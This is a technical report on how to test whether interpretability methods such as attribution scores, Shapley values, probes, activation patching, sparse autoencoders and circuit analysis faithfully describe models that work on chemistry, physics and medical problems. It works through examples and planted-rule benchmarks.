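# How to test whether an interpretability method tells the truth about a model that solves scientific problems

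## What does an interpretability method claim, and why is the claim hard to check?

Interpretability is the study of what trained models have learned and how they turn inputs into outputs. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training on examples sets those numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

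An interpretability method is a procedure that takes a trained model and returns a claim about what the model's outputs depend on or how it computes them. This report covers models that work on scientific problems. Some are specialised models that take in a molecule's atoms and bonds, a planet's past positions, a grid of sea temperatures or a stretch of DNA, and return a prediction, such as whether the molecule will bind to a protein. Others are general language models that answer written questions in science and medicine. The report uses "scientific reasoning task" for the work of both kinds, without implying that a network that forecasts an orbit reasons as an astronomer does.

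Scientists can use an interpretability method's claims to audit a model or to make discoveries. They audit a model before relying on it because a network that predicts well on familiar molecules for a bad reason may fail on new ones. Discovery is possible if a network has picked up a pattern in drug binding that chemists have missed, since an accurate explanation of the network would show them the pattern. Accuracy matters most for discovery, but that is also where nobody knows the right answer to check the explanation against. Scientists therefore have to test a method on problems with known answers before they can trust it.

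### One surprising molecule, three possible causes

In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) trained networks to predict whether a molecule binds to a fictional protein. They labelled real molecules from the Zinc12 database according to binding rules they had invented, and trained the networks on those labels. One rule required three fragments: a primary amine (a nitrogen atom with two hydrogens), an ether (an oxygen between two carbons) and a phenyl group (a ring of six carbons). For one molecule that contained all three, a network correctly predicted binding, with a probability of 0.97. The team then applied an attribution method, which scores each atom's contribution to the output. The method attributed part of the output to several ring atoms that play no part in the rule.

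One possible explanation for such a picture is that the method failed. The network may use the amine, the ether and the phenyl group as it should, while the scores misdescribe what it does. Another is that the model learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not the intended rule. Because chemists choose which molecules to make and test, some fragments often occur together in collections of molecules, and a network can rely on the wrong one without losing accuracy.

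Another possibility is that the chemist was wrong and the highlighted atoms do matter to binding. Barez and colleagues mention that a model trained on chess or Go may find solutions its developers did not anticipate, and the same could happen in chemistry. Scientists would most like this explanation to be true, which is a reason to rule out the others before accepting it.

The highlighted molecule looks the same in all three cases. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that an unexpected attribution alone isn't enough to tell whether the method failed or the model took a shortcut. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) had already run into this problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced the method McCloskey's team used. They could not think of an empirical test that separated errors in the method from errors in the model and side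 effects of altering the data.

McCloskey and colleagues got further because they had invented the protein and written its binding rule themselves, so the chemist's expectation could not be wrong. To separate the remaining two causes, they edited the molecule, changing the suspicious ring atoms and inserting one more carbon between them and the amine. The edited molecule still contained all three fragments, so the right answer was still "binds", but the network's predicted probability of binding fell to 0.20. The network had not learned the rule, and the surprising scores reflected a real fault in the network. This does not prove that the score for each atom was accurate, because the edit changed the ring and the spacing together. The drop shows only that something in that part of the molecule mattered.

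A model can also have faults other than shortcuts. In another chemistry network, Sundararajan and colleagues found that several atoms of one molecule received identical scores, even though they had different neighbours and no chemist would treat them alike. The network's design did not fully mix the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms, so all atoms of the same element with the same number of bonds of each type contributed equally. The scores were correct, but the network could not distinguish between atoms in the way everyone had assumed.

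### Faithful and plausible

In the opposite case, the method highlights exactly the amine, the ether and the phenyl group. This picture is only weak evidence that the network uses the right chemistry or that the method describes the network accurately. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically while relying on very different internal mechanisms, so a correct output doesn't show which mechanism produced it. A defective method can also produce the same picture for a network that relies on a shortcut, simply by favouring conspicuous atoms, such as nitrogen and oxygen, whatever the network computes.

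*Peeling Context from Cause for Molecular Property Prediction* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with a soluble molecule in which the scores are concentrated on a nitro group (a nitrogen with two oxygens). A comment on the figure reads "Matches chemical intuition", on the grounds that nitro groups ionise in water. They generally do not, at least in neutral water, because a nitro group is polar but has no net charge. The intuition is therefore doubtful here, and even a correct one would have shown only that the scores look right to a chemist.

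*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation as plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A plausible explanation does not imply that the model was correct, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes explicit. The scores on McCloskey's ring atoms were implausible but, as far as one edit can show, faithful.

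An explanation can help people make better decisions and still misdescribe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words in a text when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with these markings than without them, because the markings would look sensible only when the answer was right. But the markings would misdescribe the model every time. Likewise, if doctors in a hospital trial did better with explanations than without, the explanations might still be wrong about the model.

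They advise keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether. A person who could tell by looking whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also advise against using answer keys that people write, because these reflect beliefs about what the model *should* do. Researchers can inspect every number inside a network, but the numbers come without a description in terms of atoms or laws. Researchers therefore judge faithfulness indirectly, by proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that conclusions drawn from these proxies can vary with the task and the model. This lack of direct evidence has led to rival definitions of a correct explanation.

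### What science gives the tester

Scientific problems offer ways to check an explanation that photographs and film reviews lack. We know from Newton's law exactly which quantities determine the pull between two bodies. Software can list every atom in a molecule that belongs to an ether. A biologist can change one base of DNA and measure whether a protein still attaches to it. Scientific inputs can also remain valid after an edit. McCloskey's extra carbon produced another valid molecule, whereas scrambling part of a photograph may produce an image unlike anything in the network's training data, and that alone may lower the network's output.

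When the relevant scientific laws are known, a tester can hope for a ground truth, meaning an explanation known to be correct, against which to score a method. But Newton's law describes planets, and a network that forecasts their orbits may not compute anything like it. A tester who knows the law will also find it hard not to look for it in the network.

*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compiles questions from ten public benchmarks, from physics to medicine, and keeps the tasks that need both subject knowledge and several steps of inference. One task is to calculate how much carbon would turn a metal oxide back into metal. The oxide forms when 49 g of potassium chlorate decomposes and the oxygen reacts with 10.8 g of a metal sample that is 20% pure. The solver can identify the metal as aluminium because it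 is abundant in the Earth's crust and reacts with both acids and bases.

The sample holds 2.16 g of aluminium, or 0.08 mol, which reacts with 0.06 mol of oxygen gas. Removing that much oxygen as carbon dioxide takes 0.06 mol of carbon, or 0.72 g. The 49 g of chlorate releases 0.6 mol of oxygen, ten times what the metal can use, so the 49 g figure has no bearing on the answer. A chemist who had worked this out would object to an explanation that highlighted "49 g". But the model's worked answer, which the paper prints, starts by converting the 49 g into moles of oxygen. If the model's computation follows its text, the highlight is faithful to the model even though the chemistry doesn't depend on that figure.

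In much of science, the true answer is unknown even about the world, let alone about the model. According to *Meaningful machine learning models and machine-learned pharmacophores from fragment screening campaigns* (2022), the true answer to the attribution problem in drug discovery is typically unknown, and models often disagree. Testers are then left with expert opinion, the standard that Jacovi and Goldberg warn against. One alternative is a planted rule, a decision rule that the test's designer puts into the data, the weights or the training of a model, as McCloskey's team did with its imaginary protein.

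### Attribution: which parts of the input mattered

Families of interpretability methods make claims of quite different strength, and a fair test checks each family against its own claim. An attribution method scores how much each part of the input (an atom, a grid cell, a DNA base, a word) contributes to one output. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input and $x'$ a baseline, an input that represents the absence of signal. Most attribution methods are designed to produce scores that add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness.

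The function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, the form in which two masses enter Newton's law of gravitation, is enough to show how the common formulas work. Its output is 6 at the point $(2,3)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$, so there are 6 units of credit to divide between the two inputs.

*Gradient times input* multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to it:

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

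The slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2=3$, so $\phi_1=2\times 3=6$. The slope with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1=2$, so $\phi_2=3\times 2=6$. The scores add up to 12, twice the output, because each slope equals the full value of the other input, so each input gets credit for the whole product.

*Integrated gradients*, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

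$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The inputs are $(2\alpha,3\alpha)$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. The slope with respect to $x_1$ is $3\alpha$, its average is $3/2$, and the score is $2\times 3/2=3$. For $x_2$, the slope is $2\alpha$, its average is 1, and the score is $3\times 1=3$. The scores add up to 6, as the fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points on the line.

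The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the $d$ inputs, which form the set $N$, and $v(S)$ is the output when the inputs in a subset $S$ have their real values and the others have their baseline values:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

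Using these weights is equivalent to switching on the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in the output when input $i$ is switched on. With two inputs there are two orders. Switching on $x_1$ first adds $f(2,0)-f(0,0)=0$, and switching it on second adds $f(2,3)-f(0,3)=6$. The average is 3, and the same calculation gives 3 for $x_2$. With $d$ inputs there are $2^d$ subsets, so when $d$ is large, software usually works from a sample.

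Integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree in this example. Small changes to it pull them apart, or move the answer for both.

| Function and input | Baseline | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ at $(2,3)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(6,\,6)$ | $(3,\,3)$ | $(3,\,3)$ |
| $x_1x_2$ at $(2,3)$ | $(2,0)$ | $(6,\,6)$ | $(0,\,6)$ | $(0,\,6)$ |
| $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(1,\,0)$ | $(1,\,0)$ | $(½,\,½)$ |
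| $1-\max(1-x,\,0)$ at $2$ | $0$ | $0$ | $1$ | $1$ |

Moving the baseline to $(2,0)$ hands all the credit to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ now differs from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the same product at $(1,1)$ to argue that both answers are valid and respond to different questions of the form "compared with what?". The minimum is familiar from chemistry, where the scarcer reagent limits the yield. Integrated gradients credit the scarce input alone, while the Shapley value splits the credit on the ground that neither reagent yields anything without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective. The function in the last row rises to 1 and then stays flat, so its slope at the input is zero and gradient times input misses the only input there is. (Sarpong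 and Commey also state that gradient times input satisfies completeness only for linear functions. The minimum is a counterexample: it is not linear, and its scores add up to the output.)

Two attribution methods can disagree about a network without either being broken, and the choice of baseline is part of the claim. Baselines are awkward to choose for molecules. McCloskey and colleagues set every atom and atom-pair feature to zero, which describes no molecule. Where the input is a geometry, *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks* (2024) notes that one may need to define a suitable path to a reference molecule, such as the path along which the structure relaxes. Even perfect scores would not show how the network gets from the highlighted atoms to its output.

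### Looking inside: probes, patching, features and circuits

The remaining methods for specialised models work on activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input.

A *probe* is a small model, often a linear formula, that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from those activations. If a probe recovers a planet's distance from the Sun from the activations of an orbit forecaster, the researcher can claim that the activations contain that distance in readable form. The probe alone does not support the further claim that the forecaster uses the distance. Barez and colleagues class such evidence as correlational and reserve causal claims for methods that intervene.

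An *intervention* changes an input or an activation on purpose and records what happens to the output. The standard form inside a network is *activation patching*. A researcher picks two inputs that differ in one respect, say molecule A with an ether and molecule B with a carbon in place of the ether's oxygen. The network processes A, and the researcher stores the activation at one location. The network then processes B twice, once normally and once with the stored activation from A written over its own at that location, while everything downstream runs as usual. With $y$ for the output, a common measure of the effect is

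$$\frac{y_{\text{patched}}-y_B}{y_A-y_B}$$

A value near 0 means that the patch had almost no effect on the output, and a value near 1 means that it was enough to turn B's output almost entirely into A's. The causal claim is that what happens at this location affects the output for the chosen pair of inputs. A value near 0 does not prove that the location is unused, since another part of the network may perform the same function.

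A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a long learned list. If an activation $a$ consists of $n$ numbers, the SAE approximates it as

$$a \approx b+\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j, \qquad m>n,$$

where $b$ is a constant, the $d_j$ are the entries, or features, and almost all of the strengths $z_j$ are zero for any one input. The researcher then looks at the inputs that make a feature active and gives it a name, perhaps "aromatic ring". That involves two claims: that the network's activations really are made up of such features, and that the name fits. The naming step is a person's judgement of what looks right, so plausibility comes in at once.

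A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out a task. Researchers look for one by intervening on many components and keeping those that matter to the task. A circuit claim is the most ambitious of these families because it describes how the network computes its answer and implies that the other components could be removed without much loss. Barez and colleagues caution that an analysis can identify a real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

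Language models offer one more kind of explanation, the *written reasoning* they produce before an answer. Using it as an explanation means claiming that the written steps led to the answer. Anyone can follow these steps without access to the model's activations, which makes this the most plausible kind of explanation. Its faithfulness still has to be tested by experiment, because if the chlorate problem was in the training data, the model could write out flawless chemistry before giving an answer it had memorized.

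## What makes an explanation correct?

An explanation can be correct about a model, or about the part of the world that the model's data came from. These standards can give different results for the same input, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues showed in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). Using data on 25,535 people from a US survey, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left out body mass index (BMI), then computed Shapley values in two ways. One method gave BMI a score of zero, while the other gave it part of the credit for predictions that the model had made without it.

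The two versions fill in missing inputs differently. Both replace the fixed baseline with an average of the output over values drawn from the data. *Interventional* Shapley values draw the missing inputs without regard to the known ones. *Conditional* Shapley values draw only from cases that match the known inputs. If $S$ is the set of known inputs, $x_S$ their values and $X_{\bar S}$ the missing inputs, the output assigned to $S$ is

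$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

A high BMI makes a large waist more likely, so under the conditional formula, learning someone's BMI changes the output that one should expect. Under the interventional formula it changes nothing, because BMI appears nowhere in the model. Chen and colleagues call the interventional version true to the model and the conditional version true to the data. (There are more than two. Sarpong and Commey mention a catalogue of four different quantities that all go by the name of Shapley values for model explanation.)

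### An input that helps without being informative

A smaller example makes the disagreement easier to see, because every score can be worked out by hand. It comes from Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, and goes back to a 2014 paper by Stefan Haufe and others. Suppose an instrument measures a signal $z$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, but also picks up interference $\eta$, which follows a standard normal distribution. A second sensor picks up only the interference:

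$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta.$$

The model $f=x_1-x_2$ recovers the label $z$ exactly. The sign of $x_1$ alone gives the right label 84% of the time. The second sensor, $x_2$, does no better than chance alone, because the interference is unrelated to the signal. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a *suppressor variable*. It improves the prediction by removing noise from another input, although it is not associated with the label.

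When $z=1$ and $\eta=0.5$, the inputs are $1.5$ and $0.5$, and the output is $1$. The slope of $f$ is $1$ with respect to $x_1$ and $-1$ with respect to $x_2$, so gradient times input gives scores of $1.5$ and $-0.5$.

Interventional Shapley values need four outputs. With no inputs known, the average output is 0. With only $x_1$ known, it is $1.5-0=1.5$, because $x_2$ averages zero. With only $x_2$ known, it is $0-0.5=-0.5$. With both known, it is 1. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can arrive gives

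$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[(1.5-0)+(1-(-0.5))\big]=1.5,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\big[(-0.5-0)+(1-1.5)\big]=-0.5,$$

the same scores as before.

The conditional version changes the two middle outputs. Since $f$ equals $z$ whenever the inputs come from the real process, the output with only $x_1$ known is the expected value of $z$ after a reading of $1.5$. That reading requires interference of $0.5$ if $z=1$, and of $2.5$ if $z=-1$. Under the normal distribution the first is $e^{(2.5^2-0.5^2)/2}=e^3\approx 20.1$ times as likely. The probability that $z=1$ is therefore $20.1/21.1\approx0.953$, and the expected value of $z$ is about $0.905$. With only $x_2$ known, the expected value of $z$ is 0, because the interference carries no information about the signal. So

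$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[(0.905-0)+(1-0)\big]\approx0.95,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\big[(0-0)+(1-0.905)\big]\approx0.05.$$

The second sensor still gets a little credit, now positive instead of negative. Knowing $x_1$ leaves some doubt about $z$, which $x_2$ removes.

### Should the second sensor get any credit?

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that crediting $x_2$ misleads scientists, and gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure changes with age, so a good model will use age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age may wrongly conclude that the disease depends on age. The paper therefore proposes a requirement called the *statistical association property*, under which a method may give an input a non-zero score only if that input is associated with the label.

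Most of the popular methods that Wilming and colleagues analysed fail this requirement, including integrated gradients and both versions of the Shapley value. Reading the model's weights directly does not help either. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that the weights in the two-sensor model, $1$ and $-1$, make the sensors look equally important. One method that meets the requirement scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, which gives 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. It succeeds because it uses statistics of the data as well as the model.

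The case for crediting $x_2$ is that the model uses it. If the second sensor breaks and reads zero, the model outputs $z+\eta$ and its accuracy drops from 100% to 84%. An engineer who saw a score of zero for $x_2$ might unplug that sensor. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends interventional scores with a simpler model, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, in which the two inputs are binary and always equal in the data. When both are 1, the conditional Shapley value gives each a score of $1/4$, even though the model ignores $x_2$. The interventional version gives $1/2$ to $x_1$ and $0$ to $x_2$.

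Janzing and colleagues base their argument on the difference between a feature of the world and the number someone enters into the model. In the two-sensor example, more interference in the world raises both readings equally and leaves the output unchanged, but entering a different number for $x_2$ changes the output one for one. They are interested in the second effect, because we can determine what an algorithm does with its inputs without knowing how those inputs affect one another outside the computer.

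To find the average output when only $x_1=1.5$ is known, the interventional method pairs that reading with values of $x_2$ that could never occur with it. The pair $(1.5,-1)$ produces an output of $2.5$, although no signal in the data is larger than 1. This is harmless for a linear formula, but a neural network trained only on pairs that differ by exactly 1 may give arbitrary outputs for other pairs. Conditional scores avoid impossible inputs, but computing them requires estimating how the inputs depend on each other. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) names this as their main disadvantage and describes the choice between the versions as an ongoing debate.

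Much of the disagreement goes away once the question is written out:

| Question about the case $z=1$, $\eta=0.5$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| How far does this reading, taken alone, shift the expected label? | 0.905 | 0 |
| How much of the output is lost if this input is set to its average and the other stays as it is? | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| How much does learning this reading change the expected output, averaged over both orders? | 0.95 | 0.05 |

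Chen and colleagues also conclude that the choice depends on the application. Their example of when an explanation should be faithful to the model is a loan applicant who wants to know what would make a bank's model approve the loan. They ranked each applicant's features by each version of the score, then set up to ten features to their averages in ranked order. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. This result was nearly guaranteed because, in a linear formula with weights $\beta_i$ and average inputs $\mu_i$, the interventional score $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ is exactly how much the output falls when the input is set to its average.

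The example in favour of explaining the data is more informative. The team took activity measurements for 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. If it drops a gene that affects the response and keeps a correlated one that doesn't, the dropped gene gets an interventional score of zero, which is accurate about the model but useless to a biologist. Conditional scores spread credit across the group, and they ranked more of the 40 genes near the top. However, the team got a similar improvement by keeping interventional scores and switching to a model that spreads weight across correlated genes. This took seconds, compared with six hours to estimate the quantities behind the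 conditional scores. So the benefit came from spreading credit, and a biologist would still need an experiment to find out which gene in each group affects the response.

This report defines faithfulness by what the model computes, so a faithful explanation has to credit the second sensor. Haufe and colleagues accept that there can be several notions of a correct explanation, but they object that people then use faithful scores as if they described the disease.

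The association requirement has a weakness of its own. Let two inputs each be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and let the label be their product. Neither input alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. A test that penalised credit for unassociated inputs would fail every method that explained this model properly. Interactions between genes, one of the things that Haufe and colleagues say scientists hope to discover, could take this form. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, concede that looking at inputs one at a time is not enough, and use a product to show it. (They print the example with inputs of 0 and 1, for which each input is in fact associated with the product. It works with $+1$ and $-1$.)

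### What kind of evidence a claim needs

People can draw conclusions from an accurate score that it does not support. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a ladder from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference to match conclusions with evidence. The lowest rung holds claims of association (A and B tend to occur together). The middle rung holds claims about interventions (changing A changes B, on average, in the cases tested). The top rung holds counterfactual claims about a single case (B would have been different here if A had been different). Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one.

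An invented blood test from Martin and Haufe can illustrate all of them. A patient was supposed to fast before the test but ate breakfast. The glucose reading $G$ depends on the carbohydrates eaten, $C$, on whether the patient has diabetes ($Y=1$) or not ($Y=0$), and on random noise $U$:

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U.$$

Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on who has diabetes. Suppose a model takes $G$ and $C$ and returns the exact probability of diabetes.

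The equation implies that among patients with a reading of 130, about 97% of those who ate 30 units of carbohydrate have diabetes, compared with fewer than 0.1% of those who ate 100, because a large breakfast is enough to explain the high reading. Conditional Shapley values reflect this association by giving a high carbohydrate intake a negative score. The association does not show that eating a large breakfast protects against diabetes, which is a claim about an intervention and is false in this invented example.

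A tester could intervene on the model by raising the carbohydrate figure in every patient's record and leaving the glucose figure unchanged. The average predicted risk would fall. That result supports the claim that the carbohydrate input affects this model's output for these patients, but it is not evidence of how breakfast affects a patient.

One healthy patient ate 100 units of carbohydrate and had a reading of 130, and the model puts the probability of diabetes below 0.1%. To find out whether the model would have predicted diabetes if the patient had skipped breakfast, a tester might change the carbohydrate figure to zero and keep the reading of 130. The probability then rises above 99.9%. But if this patient had really skipped breakfast, the reading would have been 40 points lower, at 90, and the probability would have stayed below 0.1%. The first calculation holds the reading fixed,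 while the second lets it change with the carbohydrates. Joshi and colleagues therefore require a counterfactual claim to come with a model of how the variables depend on one another. In this example, that model is the equation used to work out the reading of 90.

Martin and Haufe use the same kind of knowledge to repair the Shapley value. Their version still measures how much the expected label changes when we learn one feature's value, but it treats the other features as if someone had set them by hand. A glucose reading set by hand would no longer depend on breakfast or on diabetes, so it could not link the two, and the carbohydrate score becomes zero. The repair requires a diagram of what causes what, which may be what a scientist studying an unfamiliar disease is trying to find.

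Claims about a network's internals are open to the same mistake. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them, and judged that about half could be taken to mean more than the evidence supports. They call these gaps potential, and the figure depends on where they placed everyday verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" on the ladder. In a typical case, activation patching changes the output, and the paper describes the patched activations as *the* mechanism. The experiment shows that changing these activations is enough to change the output, but not that the network needs them or that no other part of the network would have done as well.

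### Equally accurate models with different rules

A correct explanation of one model may not hold for another model trained on the same data. If two molecular fragments almost always occur together in the training data, two equally accurate networks may rely on different fragments. A chemist who explained only one network would report one fragment, but retraining with a different random seed could produce a network that relies on the other.

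*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of features by importance can be *faithful*, *stable* and *complete* if, for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. A ranking is faithful if it follows the model's attribution scores, stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it has no ties. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking keeps that order for every model. The ranking is therefore unfaithful to the model that scores them the other way round.

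The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that such a pair of models exists. The paper proves that it does when two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and the family of models includes a swapped copy of every model. The swapped copy is just as accurate and has the two scores exchanged. Correlation between the features does not guarantee such a pair. If two instruments measure the same quantity and one is noisier, every good model may rely more on the cleaner one. The paper also argues that ordinary training with random seeds will produce both orders, but describes one step of that argument as informal.

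For someone auditing a single network, the theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. They do not need a ranking that also fits other networks, so they can have one that is faithful and complete. "Faithful" also has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this report, because the theorem takes the attribution scores as given. The theorem would apply even to a perfect attribution method, so it is not evidence that any existing method is wrong.

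The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers, who checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a deduction. The central theorem needs only the assumption about the pair of models, but Lean cannot check whether that assumption holds for a given dataset. The formulas for how lopsided the scores become rest on further assumptions, and the researchers advise treating them as order-of-magnitude predictions. They report that the ranking of features was unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. On a breast-cancer dataset, two retrained models disagreed about the order of correlated features 48% of the time, close to the 50% the theory predicts for interchangeable features.

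The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the scores, so that interchangeable features receive equal scores. Equal scores are useful to a chemist looking for a cause of binding, because they identify the two fragments that an experiment would have to separate. But they would poorly describe any one network in the example, because each network relies on one fragment and ignores the other.

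### Several explanations of one network

Even a single, fixed network may have more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the usual criteria single out one algorithm and one place in the network where it runs, using networks small enough to search almost completely. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both A and B" or "A without B, or B without A".

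The team searched in two directions, first looking for circuits. They tested every possible sub-network by deleting everything outside it, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to assign each neuron in these circuits a logical operation consistent with its activations. Each circuit allowed 535.8 different assignments on average, which makes 45,543 explanations in total.

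The second search started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. Each test ran the algorithm and the network on the same input, replaced an intermediate value in both with the value it takes on another input, and checked that the two still gave the same answer. This is a stronger test than comparing outputs because it intervenes inside the network. The search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so by the standard criteria the same network was running two different algorithms.

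Larger networks made the problem worse. When the team trained networks on logical operations and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search for circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one in the second. Training a network on several operations at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four operations. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

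These counts include explanations that are not deeply different. Two circuits that differ by one connection count separately, and so does the same algorithm placed in two different sets of neurons. XOR is also easy to reproduce because it has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added to them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show that it does. Choosing the simplest explanation did not resolve the problem in their experiments.

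One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it is useful. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues sympathetically discuss the view that an explanation could be judged by how well it helps people predict or control a model's behaviour. If either of two circuits lets a chemist predict which molecules a network will get wrong, the chemist can use whichever is more convenient.

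Joshi and colleagues object that success on one task is weak evidence for an explanation unless it rules out others that would succeed there and fail elsewhere. The comparison with mechanics has the same problem, because the two formulations agree on every experiment, whereas two circuits have only been shown to agree on the inputs and interventions that someone has tried. If the circuits make different predictions about a new molecule, running the network on it can eliminate at least one of them. If no test can distinguish them, a method that finds one circuit will lose marks when the answer key lists only the other.

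## How can a test be built in which the true explanation is known?

A tester can choose the rule first and then make a model that follows it. Researchers do this in four main ways. They plant the rule in the training data, write it directly into the weights, train a network under a constraint that makes it use a chosen circuit, or fine-tune a language model to follow the rule. Methods that give more certainty about what the model computes usually produce models less like the ones scientists use.

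### Planting a rule in the data

In a test like McCloskey's, with its invented protein, only the labels are artificial. The molecules are real, and chemists use the same kind of network and training. The tester can guarantee that the labels follow the rule, but has to assume that a network that predicts them well also uses the rule.

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) dispute the assumption that a network trained on data with a planted pattern must use that pattern. They study graph neural networks, which take in nodes and the links between them (for a molecule, atoms and bonds). High accuracy shows only that a network has found some way to predict the labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises how the network's actual rule can differ from the planted pattern.

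A network may detect one pattern and treat everything else as the default. One popular benchmark consists of artificial graphs that contain either a "house" (a square with a triangle on top) or a ring of five nodes. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on such graphs and converted each of its steps into a readable decision tree. The network had learned to recognise only the house and classed any graph without one as a ring. The answer key for a ring graph lists the ring's five nodes, so a method that accurately described this network would lose marks.

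A network may also need only part of the pattern. According to *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021), in a benchmark built around a house-shaped pattern, a square or a triangle alone predicts the label almost as well as the whole house. If a network relies on the triangle, a faithful explanation covers only three of the five nodes in the answer key.

The mismatch can also make a bad method look good. When the task is to classify a node by its surroundings, a method that marks the nearest nodes may score well even though it ignores the neural network. And a network that has learned its task badly has no good explanation to find. In *B-XAIC Dataset*, Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) trained four networks to detect rings of more than six atoms, and the best reached only 70% on a measure that weights both classes equally.

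A model trained on real data can also solve a task in a way the tester didn't expect. Müller and colleagues' readable network decided whether a protein was an enzyme by counting certain chemical structures, and didn't use the connections between amino acids. A biologist who had based the answer key on those connections would have marked down every faithful explanation.

Faber and colleagues still recommend synthetic data with a known answer. Their objection means the tester has to show separately that the network uses the planted rule.

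### Writing the rule into the weights

A tester can avoid the problem by setting a network's weights directly instead of training it. Matuszek and colleagues did this by hand in WOMBAT for 14 networks, each of which detects one molecular fragment. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automates the process for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with a compiler that turns a short program into weights.

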